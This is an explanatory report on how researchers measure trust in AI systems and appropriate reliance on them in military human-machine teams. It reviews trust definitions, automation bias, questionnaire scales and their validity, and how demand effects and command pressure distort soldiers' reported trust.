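# Measuring trust and appropriate reliance on AI in military human-machine teams

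## What trust and reliance mean, and what a measurement must show

Armed forces are adopting AI systems to support military decisions. Some warn of an incoming attack, some label a radar contact as friend or enemy, and some draft plans. A person usually decides whether to act on the system's output. Researchers who study these human-machine teams try to find out whether that person trusts the system, and whether they follow it when, and only when, they should.

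A good first case is a planning officer on a military staff, the group of officers and specialists who gather information, work out options and write orders for a commander. Each member watches one area, such as intelligence or supply, and, according to a handbook from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, assesses how news in that area affects the options under development. Each option is called a course of action (COA), a candidate plan for reaching the objective. According to a reading for the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy, US joint planners analyse the mission, develop COAs and then wargame them, playing each one through against the enemy's likely responses. Sri Lanka Navy doctrine has a similar sequence, at the end of which the staff compares the surviving COAs against set criteria and against each other, and the commander chooses.

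Now suppose that an AI system drafts one of the COAs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which receives a campaign objective, assigns parts of the job to subordinate AI agents that model supply, strikes and intelligence collection, and combines their results into a plan. The scenario is hypothetical, but the US Department of War launched a similar capability, Agent Network, in June 2026. Its AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The officer reads the draft an hour before the commander's briefing and can accept, change or reject it.

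Suppose she accepts the plan, and its supply section has a brigade arriving a day later than its strike section does. Richard and colleagues describe this as a characteristic fault of such systems, since each part can be sound on its own and the defect appears only when the system combines them. Her acceptance is reliance, which an observer can record. It does not reveal her trust, which is an attitude. She may have thought the system excellent, or she may have had doubts and no time to act on them. Whether her reliance was appropriate depends on how good the plan was and whether she would have done better without it.

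### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability", and this definition is the usual starting point. The agent can be a machine or another person acting on their behalf.

Both conditions matter. If the officer could check every line of the draft against a known answer, she would have no need to trust the system. And if nothing bad could come of a poor plan, it would hardly matter to her whether the system helped. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review from George Mason University and the US Air Force Academy, calls trust "effectively meaningless" where there is no possibility of negative consequences. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017) similarly proposes that trust can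 affect how far an operator depends on a machine only if the operator has a salient choice and runs some risk. By this definition, an experiment on trust must expose participants to some risk, because a volunteer who clicks through imaginary plans may tick "I trust this system" without risking anything.

Other definitions treat trust as an intention (a willingness to make oneself vulnerable) or as the act of relying itself. Lee and See resist these definitions because of the problems they cause for measuring trust. They borrow from social psychology the idea that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an officer may believe the system's earlier plans were sound, feel well disposed towards it and intend to use today's draft, but not use it because the network fails or her superior wants a plan done by hand.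 Operators may also skip an aid they trust because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence affect behaviour too, so a researcher who defines trust as use will count their effects as trust and cannot test whether trust leads to use.

Lee and See use *calibration* to mean the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. On their graph of trust against capability, good calibration lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a faulty automated navigation system, which carried them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed distrust, rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them.

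Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when a system's capability changes. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to particular functions of the system. An officer might have good reason to trust a system's supply estimates but doubt its assessment of the enemy. A single score for "trust in the system" would obscure both.

The graph is a useful picture, but it is hard to place a person on it. A five on a seven-point trust scale does not correspond to any particular rate of correct plans, so a researcher cannot tell from the score whether someone sits above the diagonal. Capability is also hard to establish. Richard and colleagues point out that operators' reliance can be calibrated only against a defined baseline of performance, and a planning agent that accumulates memory may not perform next month as it did in testing.

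### When following the machine is a mistake

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right, or better than one's own judgement, and rejecting it when it is not. Over-reliance is accepting advice that one should have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that one should have accepted. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress discrimination, which means telling good advice from bad and acting on the difference. Someone who approves every output of a system that is right 95 times in 100 will get good results without discriminating at all.

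A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence for or against appropriate reliance. Richard and colleagues observe that approvals become more frequent both as a system gets more reliable and as approval becomes routine. A log of approvals looks the same in both cases, so they want commands to record when and why operators reject a recommendation.

*Automation bias*, a narrower idea than over-reliance, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) give the example of a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction. The pilot shows automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with the instruction, but makes the same error without the bias if nothing in the cockpit contradicts it. The paper distinguishes a weak form, in which people never consult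 the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which people know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. It also excludes cases where operators had no reasonable chance to check, which is debatable because the outward behaviour and the harm can be identical. To apply these distinctions, researchers need to record what evidence was within reach, whether the person looked at it, and how much time they had.

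The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that simple practice does not cure complacency, a related failure in which people monitor a machine too little while other tasks compete for their attention. The review found it in experts as well as novices. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examined air defence incidents involving the US Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis combat system. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the study, concludes from the comparison that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their training and doctrine can build in automation bias. An operator who follows the machine because the drill requires it might score quite low on a trust questionnaire.

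People also err by relying on AI too little. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research on *algorithm aversion*, in which people discount or override an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. A study that counts only over-reliance would miss this error.

### Alarms, identifications and drafts

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on alarms, where "reliance" has a narrower meaning. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested that users' trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance and reliance. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the relation between reliance and compliance*, define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. For example, a soldier complies by taking cover when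 a rocket alarm sounds, and relies on the alarm by continuing to work while it is silent.

False alarms can reduce reliance as well as compliance, although the distinction suggests that they should reduce only compliance and that missed threats should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, an Army-funded study of 32 students who kept a joystick on a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and a fourth group's aid missed 32 failures. As expected, the students with the false-alarm aid went along with only 35% of its false alarms. But they also tracked the target worse than the perfect-aid group when their aid was silent, apparently because they had begun to check the gauge themselves. The groups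 were small, about eight people each, but the result is a reason not to treat compliance and reliance as independent measures.

Writers on AI advice now mostly use "reliance" for both behaviours, and that broader sense suits the officer with her draft plan. The older distinction still helps in comparing the aids that soldiers use:

- An alerting system gives a signal or stays silent, so a researcher can count responses to each.
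- A target-identification aid attaches a label, such as "hostile aircraft", which an operator can compare with other sensors if there is time.
- A language model that drafts a plan or an intelligence report produces pages of text with many separate claims. The officer may keep half of it and rewrite the rest.

An omission from a model's draft is the counterpart of an alarm that stays silent. An officer can correct every sentence in the draft and still rely completely on the model to identify threats, and so could miss one that the draft omits.

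### What makes a measurement valid

Researchers use three kinds of validity to judge whether a measurement supports the conclusion that someone wants to draw from it.

*Construct validity* concerns whether an instrument measures what it is named after. If researchers ask air defence operators to rate their system's accuracy and report the ratings as "trust", they have relabelled a belief about performance. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* finds this practice in the literature and cautions against depending on it alone.

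*Criterion validity* is how strongly a score correlates with an independent outcome that matters. A trust questionnaire for drone crews would have it if scores in March predicted which crews would accept a false target identification in April.

*External validity* is how well a result holds in another setting. If captains in a classroom reject most of the faulty COAs they see, the finding has external validity for war only if captains in a headquarters under missile attack would do much the same. External validity depends as much on the participants as on the setting. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

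### Three problems that every study faces

An experiment that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation* shows that attitude and behaviour can differ. Students flew a simple simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Those students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges never were. Six times the aid gave an instruction that the other displays contradicted, and on average the students followed 3.92 of the six. Afterwards, they put the accuracy of the aid's instructions at about 82%, when it was 94%. They would fall on the distrust side of Lee and See's graph, yet they over-relied on the aid. An accuracy estimate is a belief and not quite trust, so the experiment does not show that trust is irrelevant, but it does show that a researcher who infers behaviour from opinion could be badly wrong.

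People may rely on a system more or less than their reported trust would suggest. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review from US Army and Navy laboratories, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) cite users who reported high trust but chose manual control, and others who reported low trust but relied on a poor system anyway, particularly under heavy workload. They conclude that trust levels do not predict what a user will decide, and would rather study the decision itself. Lee and See hold that people tend to rely on automation they trust, though trust guides reliance without fully determining it. The two positions are close, because a tendency across many people can be real and still be of little use for predicting what one officer will do with one plan.

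The right answer may also be unknown. Skitka could score every response because her gauges were always correct, but a COA has no such reference. Nobody carries out a plan the commander rejects, so its merits remain a matter of opinion, and the enemy reacts to the plan that goes ahead. Richard and colleagues also expect that two staffs who give the same problem to the same planning system will receive different options without either having made an error. If an officer rejects one plan and her counterpart accepts the other, a researcher has no obvious standard for calling either of them wrong.

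Finally, the stakes in a study are not real, and it is hard to say whether this makes measured reliance too high or too low. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes research on automation bias, which finds that people are often overconfident in AI, and on algorithm aversion, which finds that they grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* also reports that people rely on themselves when risk is high. Drnec and colleagues, however, report that automation bias and complacency tend to increase when workload and consequences are both high. CSET has called for more research on trust under operational conditions. This would help, but even an exercise lacks a real enemy trying to kill the participants. War brings danger and overload together, so a researcher who finds 30% over-reliance in a quiet room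 cannot tell whether the figure would be higher or lower in combat.

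## Questionnaires that ask people how much they trust a system

The most direct way to find out whether an officer trusts a planning system is to ask her. Researchers usually do this with a scale, a set of statements (called items) that she rates. Her answer to any single item may depend on how she reads a word, so averaging her ratings over several items gives a steadier measure.

According to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used trust scale is a 12-item checklist. Engineers in Buffalo, New York, developed it for the US Air Force and first published it in a technical report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), though most researchers cite the 2000 journal version.

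### How 138 words became 12 statements

Jian and colleagues started their questionnaire from vocabulary, whereas earlier questionnaires started from theorists' ideas about what trust consists of. They collected 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires, and asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English which ones were related to trust. The students also wrote their own descriptions of trust, which supplied more words. The team then dropped the unrelated and ambiguous words, leaving 96.

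Next, 120 people at the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some rated the words with automated systems in mind, some with other people in mind, and some with trust in general in mind. The team kept 30 words with strong ratings, and another 30 participants judged how similar the words were in each of the 435 possible pairs. The team then used cluster analysis to group the words by similarity and wrote 12 statements from the groups. For example, "cruel" and "harm" led to "The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome". "Familiarity" resembled no other word, so it got its own statement, "I am familiar with the system".

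Nobody used a machine during this process. The participants judged single words, but the finished scale consists of sentences. Expert reviewers for a database of scales at George Mason University rated the quality of the checklist's development at 46%. They found no test of reliability or validity in the original paper and could not tell whether the team had tried out the statements.

Respondents answer each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five items are negative, such as "I am wary of the system", and the other seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable". To get a single score, a researcher reverses the answers to the negative items, so that a 1 becomes a 7 and a 2 becomes a 6, and then adds up or averages all 12 answers.

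### Is distrust the same as low trust?

Reversing the answers makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues believed they had shown this, but their result is about the meanings of words. When people thought about automated systems, a word's average rating for trust correlated at −0.95 with its rating for distrust, where −1 would be perfect opposition. An officer who knows that the two words are opposites may still think a planning system highly competent and be wary of it.

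A single score can hide such a person. Suppose one officer suspects nothing but is only moderately impressed by the system. She answers 1 to all five negative items and 4 to all seven positive ones, and scores 63 out of 84. A second officer admires the system but has real misgivings about it. He gets the same score by answering 4 to every negative item, 6 to six of the positive ones and 7 to the last.

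Factor analysis offers a better test, because it uses people's answers about a system they have worked with. It looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If distrust were only low trust, the items should form a single group. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) ran this analysis for the Army Research Laboratory in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, using data from six experiments. Participants worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment and filled in the checklist after each trial. The team discarded 101 of the 604 completed forms, including some with the same answer to all 12 items and some with contradictory answers. Many of the remaining 503 forms came from the same people, so the team also analysed a smaller set with one form from each of 91 participants.

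In both sets, the items formed two groups, five negative and seven positive, which together accounted for 72% of the variation in answers in the larger set and 76% in the smaller. The two groups had correlations of 0.56 and 0.69 after the negative items were reverse-scored, so people who trusted more tended to distrust less. The familiarity item fitted worst, understandably, since an operator can know a system well and still consider it useless.

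McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of items, but point out that the wording may have caused the split. Some people answer negative statements differently from positive ones whatever the subject, and every distrust item in this checklist is negative. The factor analyses therefore cannot show whether the split comes from the wording or from a real difference between trust and distrust.

Wright and colleagues tried to show that separate trust and distrust scores are useful by re-analysing one experiment, in which 20 people classified possible threats with an agent's help. The single combined score fell when participants had to fill in the agent's missing reasoning themselves. Most of that fall was in trust, which dropped from 5.16 to 4.50 (just short of statistical significance), while distrust did not change significantly. Participants' estimates of the agent's reliability also correlated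 with their trust scores in all four conditions, but with their distrust scores in only one. Twenty people are too few to settle much, but reporting both scores takes no extra work, and anyone who wants the single score can compute it from them.

### Validation, and what researchers do to validated scales

McGrath and colleagues gave the checklist the broader validation it had lacked. In each of two studies, 270 Americans recruited online read a short story about an AI application, such as an assistant that recommends phone plans. In one version the assistant had previously found a good plan, and in another it had left the customer with poor reception for six months. Trust scores were much higher for the good assistant. They also predicted whether people said they would follow the assistant's advice. A statistical model that included trust explained more than 70% of the variation in those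 intentions.

That result is strong, but both measures are questionnaire answers, given minutes apart about an imaginary situation. Someone who has just ticked "I can trust the system" is likely to tick "I would follow the system's recommendation" too. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that intentions are a limited guide to behaviour and call for studies of actual use.

Answers to the checklist's items were also highly consistent with each other, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Alpha is the usual measure of this consistency and approaches 1 as the items in a scale agree more closely. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, recommend at least 0.8 for an established scale, but they warn that alpha rises as a scale gets longer and that it assumes the items measure one thing. A high alpha therefore cannot settle the dispute over distrust. Razin and Feigh also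 treat values above 0.95 as a sign of redundancy. The checklist scored just below that, but some of its items still overlap. In the Army Research Laboratory data, answers to "dependable" and "reliable" correlated at 0.90.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found evidence that the original checklist is skewed towards positive ratings. If so, an average of 5 out of 7 does not show that a crew trusts its equipment in any absolute sense. Comparing two systems rated on the same checklist is safer, since the skew should affect both.

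Such comparisons would be more common if researchers used fewer different scales. McGrath and colleagues report that the 2021 review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* identified 30 scales, along with many single questions. The review found that researchers most often wrote their own measures, frequently without validating them. Even two established scales may not measure the same thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared the Jian checklist with a scale by Chancey and colleagues and found that each measured a different kind of trust.

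Researchers also alter the scales they borrow by dropping items, rewording them, or replacing "the system" with the name of a product. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) notes that such changes can easily undermine a measure's validity. An altered scale may still work well, but the evidence that the original is valid no longer applies to it. The experiment that Wright and colleagues re-analysed, for example, used a modified checklist.

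Evaluators can have good reasons to tailor the questions, because they want to know about a specific machine doing a specific task. "The system has integrity," for example, is an odd item for a target-recognition aid. Lee (2025), in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, piloted a questionnaire for test engineers with items written for the machine and task. The tailored questions made the results easier to interpret, though some participants appear to have copied and pasted their responses.

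### A shorter scale for defence testing

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, developed a trust scale intended for military testing. Wojton, Porter and colleagues published it in 2020 as the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Four of its nine items concern understanding ("I understand the system's limitations") and the other five concern performance ("The system performs the way it should"). No item is about whether the machine is deceptive or underhanded.

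The two parts are useful because low scores on each need different remedies. If pilots report that they don't understand a collision-avoidance system well, they may need better training. If they understand it well but rate its performance poorly, engineers may need to improve the system.

Wojton and colleagues tested TOAST on military-affiliated and civilian samples. The items fell into the two intended groups, and TOAST scores predicted scores on related measures. As with the Jian checklist, these results show that people's answers agree with their other answers, but not whether they agree with what people do.

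### Do the ratings predict use?

Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested whether TOAST scores respond to a system's quality. They had 294 online participants sort live bullets from empty casings, either by hand or with an automated aid called Helper that was right 90% or 60% of the time. After the first round, TOAST scores had fallen among people with the 60% Helper and held steady among people with the 90% Helper.

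In a later round, participants chose whether to hand over items in batches of four, and the penalty for a mistake varied from 1 to 100 points. When the penalty was one point, 56% sorted by hand, and about two-thirds did so at most of the larger penalties. The researchers calculated how steeply each person moved towards manual sorting as the penalty grew. The correlation between this slope and the person's final TOAST score was effectively zero (−0.03).

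However, the slope is an odd measure of reliance, because a participant who always used Helper and one who never used it would both have a slope of zero. The experiment shows that TOAST did not predict how people reacted to rising penalties, but it does not show whether high scorers used Helper more overall. It gives no support to Porter and Fealing's recommendation, made a few months earlier, that evaluators use TOAST to predict when operators will misuse or neglect a system.

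A study at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, which is closer to military work, also used two kinds of scale that are easy to confuse. A *trait* scale measures propensity to trust, a person's general readiness to trust machines before using any particular one. A typical item is "My tendency to trust machines is high". A *state* scale, such as the Jian checklist, measures trust in one system at one time. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports that propensity matters most at the start and less as a person gains experience with the system. A unit's high average on a trait scale therefore provides information about its members but little about their equipment.

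Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, recruited 17 Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each completed a six-item propensity questionnaire, then did four trials of about five minutes on a computer simulation with four simultaneous jobs: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. Automation was available for every job. It was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two, in random order. The aviators filled in the Jian checklist after each trial.

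The software recorded three behaviours. *Delegation* meant switching the automation on without a prompt. *Compliance* meant switching it on after a prompt, which appeared when performance dipped. *Reliance* meant the time the automation stayed on, a narrower sense than elsewhere in this field.

Aviators with a higher propensity to trust machines reported more trust in this system (p = .047, just under the usual .05 threshold). But neither trait nor state trust significantly predicted any of the three behaviours. The lowest p-value was .386, for state trust and compliance. The aviators also used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability.

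Participants delegated resource management to the automation in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload as high. Each additional 10% of time with the automation switched on was associated with about one more point on the task score.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that a gap exists between belief and behaviour, and that researchers should move beyond questionnaires. Their sample is too small to fully support that conclusion. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between propensity and use were 0.3, which would be worth knowing about, a study of this size would miss it about four times in five. The tests of state trust used somewhat more data, because each aviator filled in four checklists,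 but these came from the same 17 people. A null result here is compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one.

The design may also have weakened the link. Five minutes is a short time to learn whether an aid is right 70% or 90% of the time, although Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both good enough. Nothing bad happened to anyone who chose wrongly, so the study largely lacked the vulnerability that is part of Lee and See's definition of trust. The checklist also gave one score for the whole system, while the aviators chose separately for each job.

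Other research supports this, though. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the studies that had correlated the two and found the average correlation across people was "quite low". In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as much as it raised use.

Given these findings, a commander should not use trust scores to identify which operators will rely too much on a new aid. A rise in the average score can still help an engineer judge whether people noticed an improvement, as long as the engineer expects use to change less than the scores do.

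### What only a questionnaire can reach

The weak link between trust ratings and use is also a reason to keep using questionnaires, because a log of use is not enough to measure trust. Porter and Fealing point out that people may rely on a machine because they are bored, or because the job is too much for one person, whatever they think of the machine. An air defence operator with seconds to respond and no manual alternative will use the automated system every time, even if she believes it is dangerous.

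Her beliefs matter even when they do not change her current behaviour, because they may affect what she does once she has a choice and may contain information that the developers lack. A low score does not show why her trust is low, so it helps to ask for reasons as well. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* describes an Army project that gathered both ratings and qualitative evidence from more than 80 soldiers in table-top, simulated and force-on-force settings, and produced a survey specifically for AI weapon systems.

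Timing limits all of these instruments. Answering twelve questions interrupts the work, so researchers usually wait until the end of a trial, when a moment of doubt halfway through may have faded. For studies that need frequent ratings, McGrath and colleagues cut the Jian checklist to three items (confidence, reliability and trust), and the short form distinguished good systems from bad ones about as well as the full version. Researchers can record physiological signals continuously, but these are harder to interpret. All questionnaires also depend on soldiers feeling free to answer honestly.

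## Pressure on military personnel to report the expected answer

Military personnel have several reasons not to answer a trust questionnaire honestly. Suppose a general tells the staff of a headquarters that their new AI planning system is the future of the force. A captain there finds the system mediocre, but later rates her trust in it at 6 out of 7 because she thinks her superiors want a high score.

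Reporting the expected answer is a *demand effect*, a change in answers or behaviour caused by what participants think the researcher or their institution wants. The classic account is Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). While preparing research on hypnosis, Orne's team looked for a task so dull that ordinary volunteers would refuse it. They gave people a stack of some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and took away their watches. The volunteers were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Other volunteers worked for hours even though a card told them to tear up every sheet they finished. They said afterwards that they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar.

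These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, but they suggested to Orne that volunteers want a study to succeed. They pick up cues about its purpose from rumours, the recruitment pitch and the procedure, and behave in ways that support the hypothesis, mostly without realising it. In a more formal experiment, two groups each spent four hours in a comfortable, well-lit room. The researchers gave one group the trappings of a sensory deprivation study, including a red panic button. They gave the other group no button and told its 10 members that they were controls. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, but only six of the differences were significant, even at a lenient 10% threshold.

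### Four pressures on a soldier's answer

Soldiers can guess a study's aim, as Orne's volunteers did. Evaluators often ask for trust ratings before and after people use a system, and Orne remarked that "even the dullest college student" knows a change is expected when a test is given twice. Political scientists have since disputed how much this matters. In 2021, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston recommended before-and-after designs "whenever possible", but *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* objects that their evidence came from only six experiments, all on convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers. Claims that trust rose during an exercise, such as the US Air Force's claim about an AI planning experiment, are open to doubt because participants may have reported the change they thought was expected.

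Rank adds a pressure that Orne's students did not face. A captain's commander writes her evaluation and gives her orders, whereas the students' experimenter had no power over them once they left the room. The captain may defer to her commander's view of the system even if she expects no reward.

Career incentives can influence what personnel report even without direct contact with a superior. If senior leaders have staked their reputations on AI, an officer may reasonably suspect that enthusiasm will help her career and that being seen as obstructive will not.

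Professional norms can instead lower trust ratings. Pilots, intelligence analysts and planners take pride in checking things for themselves, and some may not want to admit how much they rely on a machine. Heavy-handed promotion of a system could have a similar effect, since Orne suspected that people who become fully aware of what an experimenter wants sometimes "lean over backwards to be honest" and err in the opposite direction. Researchers therefore cannot assume that pressure always inflates trust scores, or correct for it by taking a point off everyone's rating.

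### Evidence that the effect is small

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants give the answers they think researchers expect. They repeated established political science experiments in five online surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one experiment, participants read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. Some versions described the country as a democracy. Before the experiments, Mummolo and Peterson told some participants, chosen at random, what result the researchers expected.

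The experiments produced much the same results whether or not people knew the hypothesis. Even on pessimistic assumptions, Mummolo and Peterson calculated that demand effects would raise a typical result from about 18 percentage points to about 21. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the evidence from experimental economics, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

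There are good reasons not to extend this result to soldiers. The participants were answering strangers online and faced no consequences for disappointing the researchers. When Mummolo and Peterson offered a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis, the effect of calling the country a democracy grew by 14 percentage points among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The bonus had no detectable effect in samples from a commercial survey company, or on average across all the experiments. Still, some people can evidently shift their answers when they have a reason to, and a good evaluation from a commander is a stronger incentive than a 25-cent bonus.

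Inattention may also explain part of the result. Mummolo and Peterson point out that many participants could not pick out the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses this objection and credits it to a researcher named Sood. Officers who know that their general cares about the answers will probably pay more attention.

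Finally, Mummolo and Peterson tested whether demand changes the *difference* between two conditions. Suppose soldiers would honestly rate a good system at 5 and a poor one at 4, but pressure adds a point to both ratings. The difference is still one point, so their method would show no demand effect. As with the positive skew in the Jian checklist, researchers could still safely compare the two systems, but the 6 would overstate the soldiers' honest rating of the good one.

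### Routine false reporting in the US Army

Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, give reason to expect more distorted reporting inside an army. They held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, about how units cope with more requirements than they can meet. An earlier Army War College study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Officers could seldom report that required work had not been done, so they reported it as complete.

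One captain described squads that picked their smartest member to take an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90% of his unit's vehicles were ready, knowing that they would break down if anyone ordered them to move. An officer said of a mandatory form on travel risks that soldiers know "what answers the survey wants" and click them. Staff officers at the Pentagon, who received much of this information, told Wong and Gerras that they did not believe it.

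Ratings of partner forces in the field are the closest parallel to ratings of an AI system, because in both cases the institution wants what is being rated to succeed. According to one colonel, these ratings fell when a new American unit arrived and rose as it prepared to leave. This pattern let each unit show improvement during its deployment, regardless of the partner force's actual quality.

The discussions also show how professional self-image affects a first answer. Officers usually began by denying that they had ever made a false report. Admissions came only after about 20 minutes of conversation, so a questionnaire would have recorded the denials.

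Wong and Gerras did not measure how often officers lie, and the people they spoke with were not a random sample of the Army. Most of their examples concern compliance paperwork that officers considered pointless, and an officer who invents the date of a counselling session may still answer a researcher honestly. Their findings apply more closely to a trust survey if respondents come to see it as one more requirement to satisfy. Neither this study nor Mummolo and Peterson's measured how far pressure shifts soldiers' ratings of an AI system, so an analyst cannot use either to correct a brigade's average rating.

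### The push to adopt AI in 2026

The Department of War (2026) made AI adoption a priority for the whole US force in a strategy memorandum of 9 January. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and told leaders to manage adoption rates as "decisive variables". He ordered officials to develop measures of how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and said these measures would be the main basis for future funding decisions. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous capabilities face a review of their resources. The memorandum also extends GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian personnel.

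Other officials have taken the same position. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that Under Secretary Emil Michael believes the department under-deployed AI in the past. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers in areas such as data sharing and test and evaluation as "operational risks". Evaluators might worry that they will be seen as such a barrier if they report that soldiers distrust a system.

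An officer whose exercise might lose money for using too little AI has an obvious reason to describe the AI as useful, even though the memorandum does not tell anyone to report high trust and its incentives apply more to programmes and commands than to individual careers. Staffs may also be under pressure to show a change that has barely begun. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), drawing on experience as a staff officer at the Pentagon and elsewhere, writes that the typical Pentagon staff officer does essentially the same work as in 1996 or 1956, while senior leaders criticise the workforce for being slow.

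### Rules on command influence

US rules offer research participants some protection. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* summarises the main rule, DoD Instruction 3216.02, which the department last amended in July 2025. The instruction prohibits officers, supervisors and others in the chain of command from influencing their subordinates to take part in research. They must also stay away from recruitment sessions and the consent process. If a study poses more than minimal risk and recruits people in groups, the ethics board must appoint an ombudsperson, an independent advocate who checks that recruiters present participation as voluntary.

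These rules protect a soldier's decision to take part but do much less to protect her answers. Most trust questionnaires would probably count as minimal risk, so they would not need an ombudsperson. The consent form must also tell her that department representatives may review the research records, which may make her less candid.

The instruction does not cover many of the surveys that matter most to a programme. Its definition of human subject research excludes operational testing and user surveys that serve solely to assess a department programme for the officials who run or oversee it. So unless some other rule applies, a programme office could ask members of a battalion what they think of a new AI tool with the battalion commander in the room.

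### Ways to reduce or measure the bias

The simplest remedy is for outsiders to collect answers anonymously. A university team could recruit soldiers without their superiors, record no names and publish only averages for large groups. The team would also have to drop details such as rank and job, which can identify someone even without a name, because a headquarters may have only one female major in its intelligence section. It then could not compare ranks, or match a soldier's answers with her later answers or her use of the system. The team would still need the military's cooperation. According to Michigan State University, the lead researcher must have approval from the command or its parent organisation, and surveys of department personnel usually need a separate review.

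Orne proposed a simple check that researchers can run before the main study. They describe the whole procedure to soldiers who will not take part in it, show them the questionnaire, and ask what the study is trying to prove and how they would answer. If these soldiers predict the same rise in trust that real participants later report, pressure to give the expected answer could explain the rise. The match does not prove that pressure caused the rise, since the soldiers may have guessed correctly that the system is good.

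A *list experiment* lets researchers estimate how many people hold a view without learning which individuals hold it. Suppose researchers randomly split 400 officers into two equal groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I drank coffee this morning", and reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same four plus "I trust the planning system less than I tell my superiors". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, the difference of 0.4 suggests that 40% of officers agree with the sensitive statement. If only 15% agree when asked openly, the 25-point gap is an estimate of the share who hide their view.

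A list experiment is less precise than a direct question. If the counts in each half of the sample have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error with 400 officers is roughly 20 percentage points either way, so with an estimate of 40%, the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Asking the same officers directly would give a margin of about five points, and a list experiment would need more than 6,000 officers to match that. List experiments also give no individual scores, so researchers cannot use them to test whether people who trust a system more also rely on it more.

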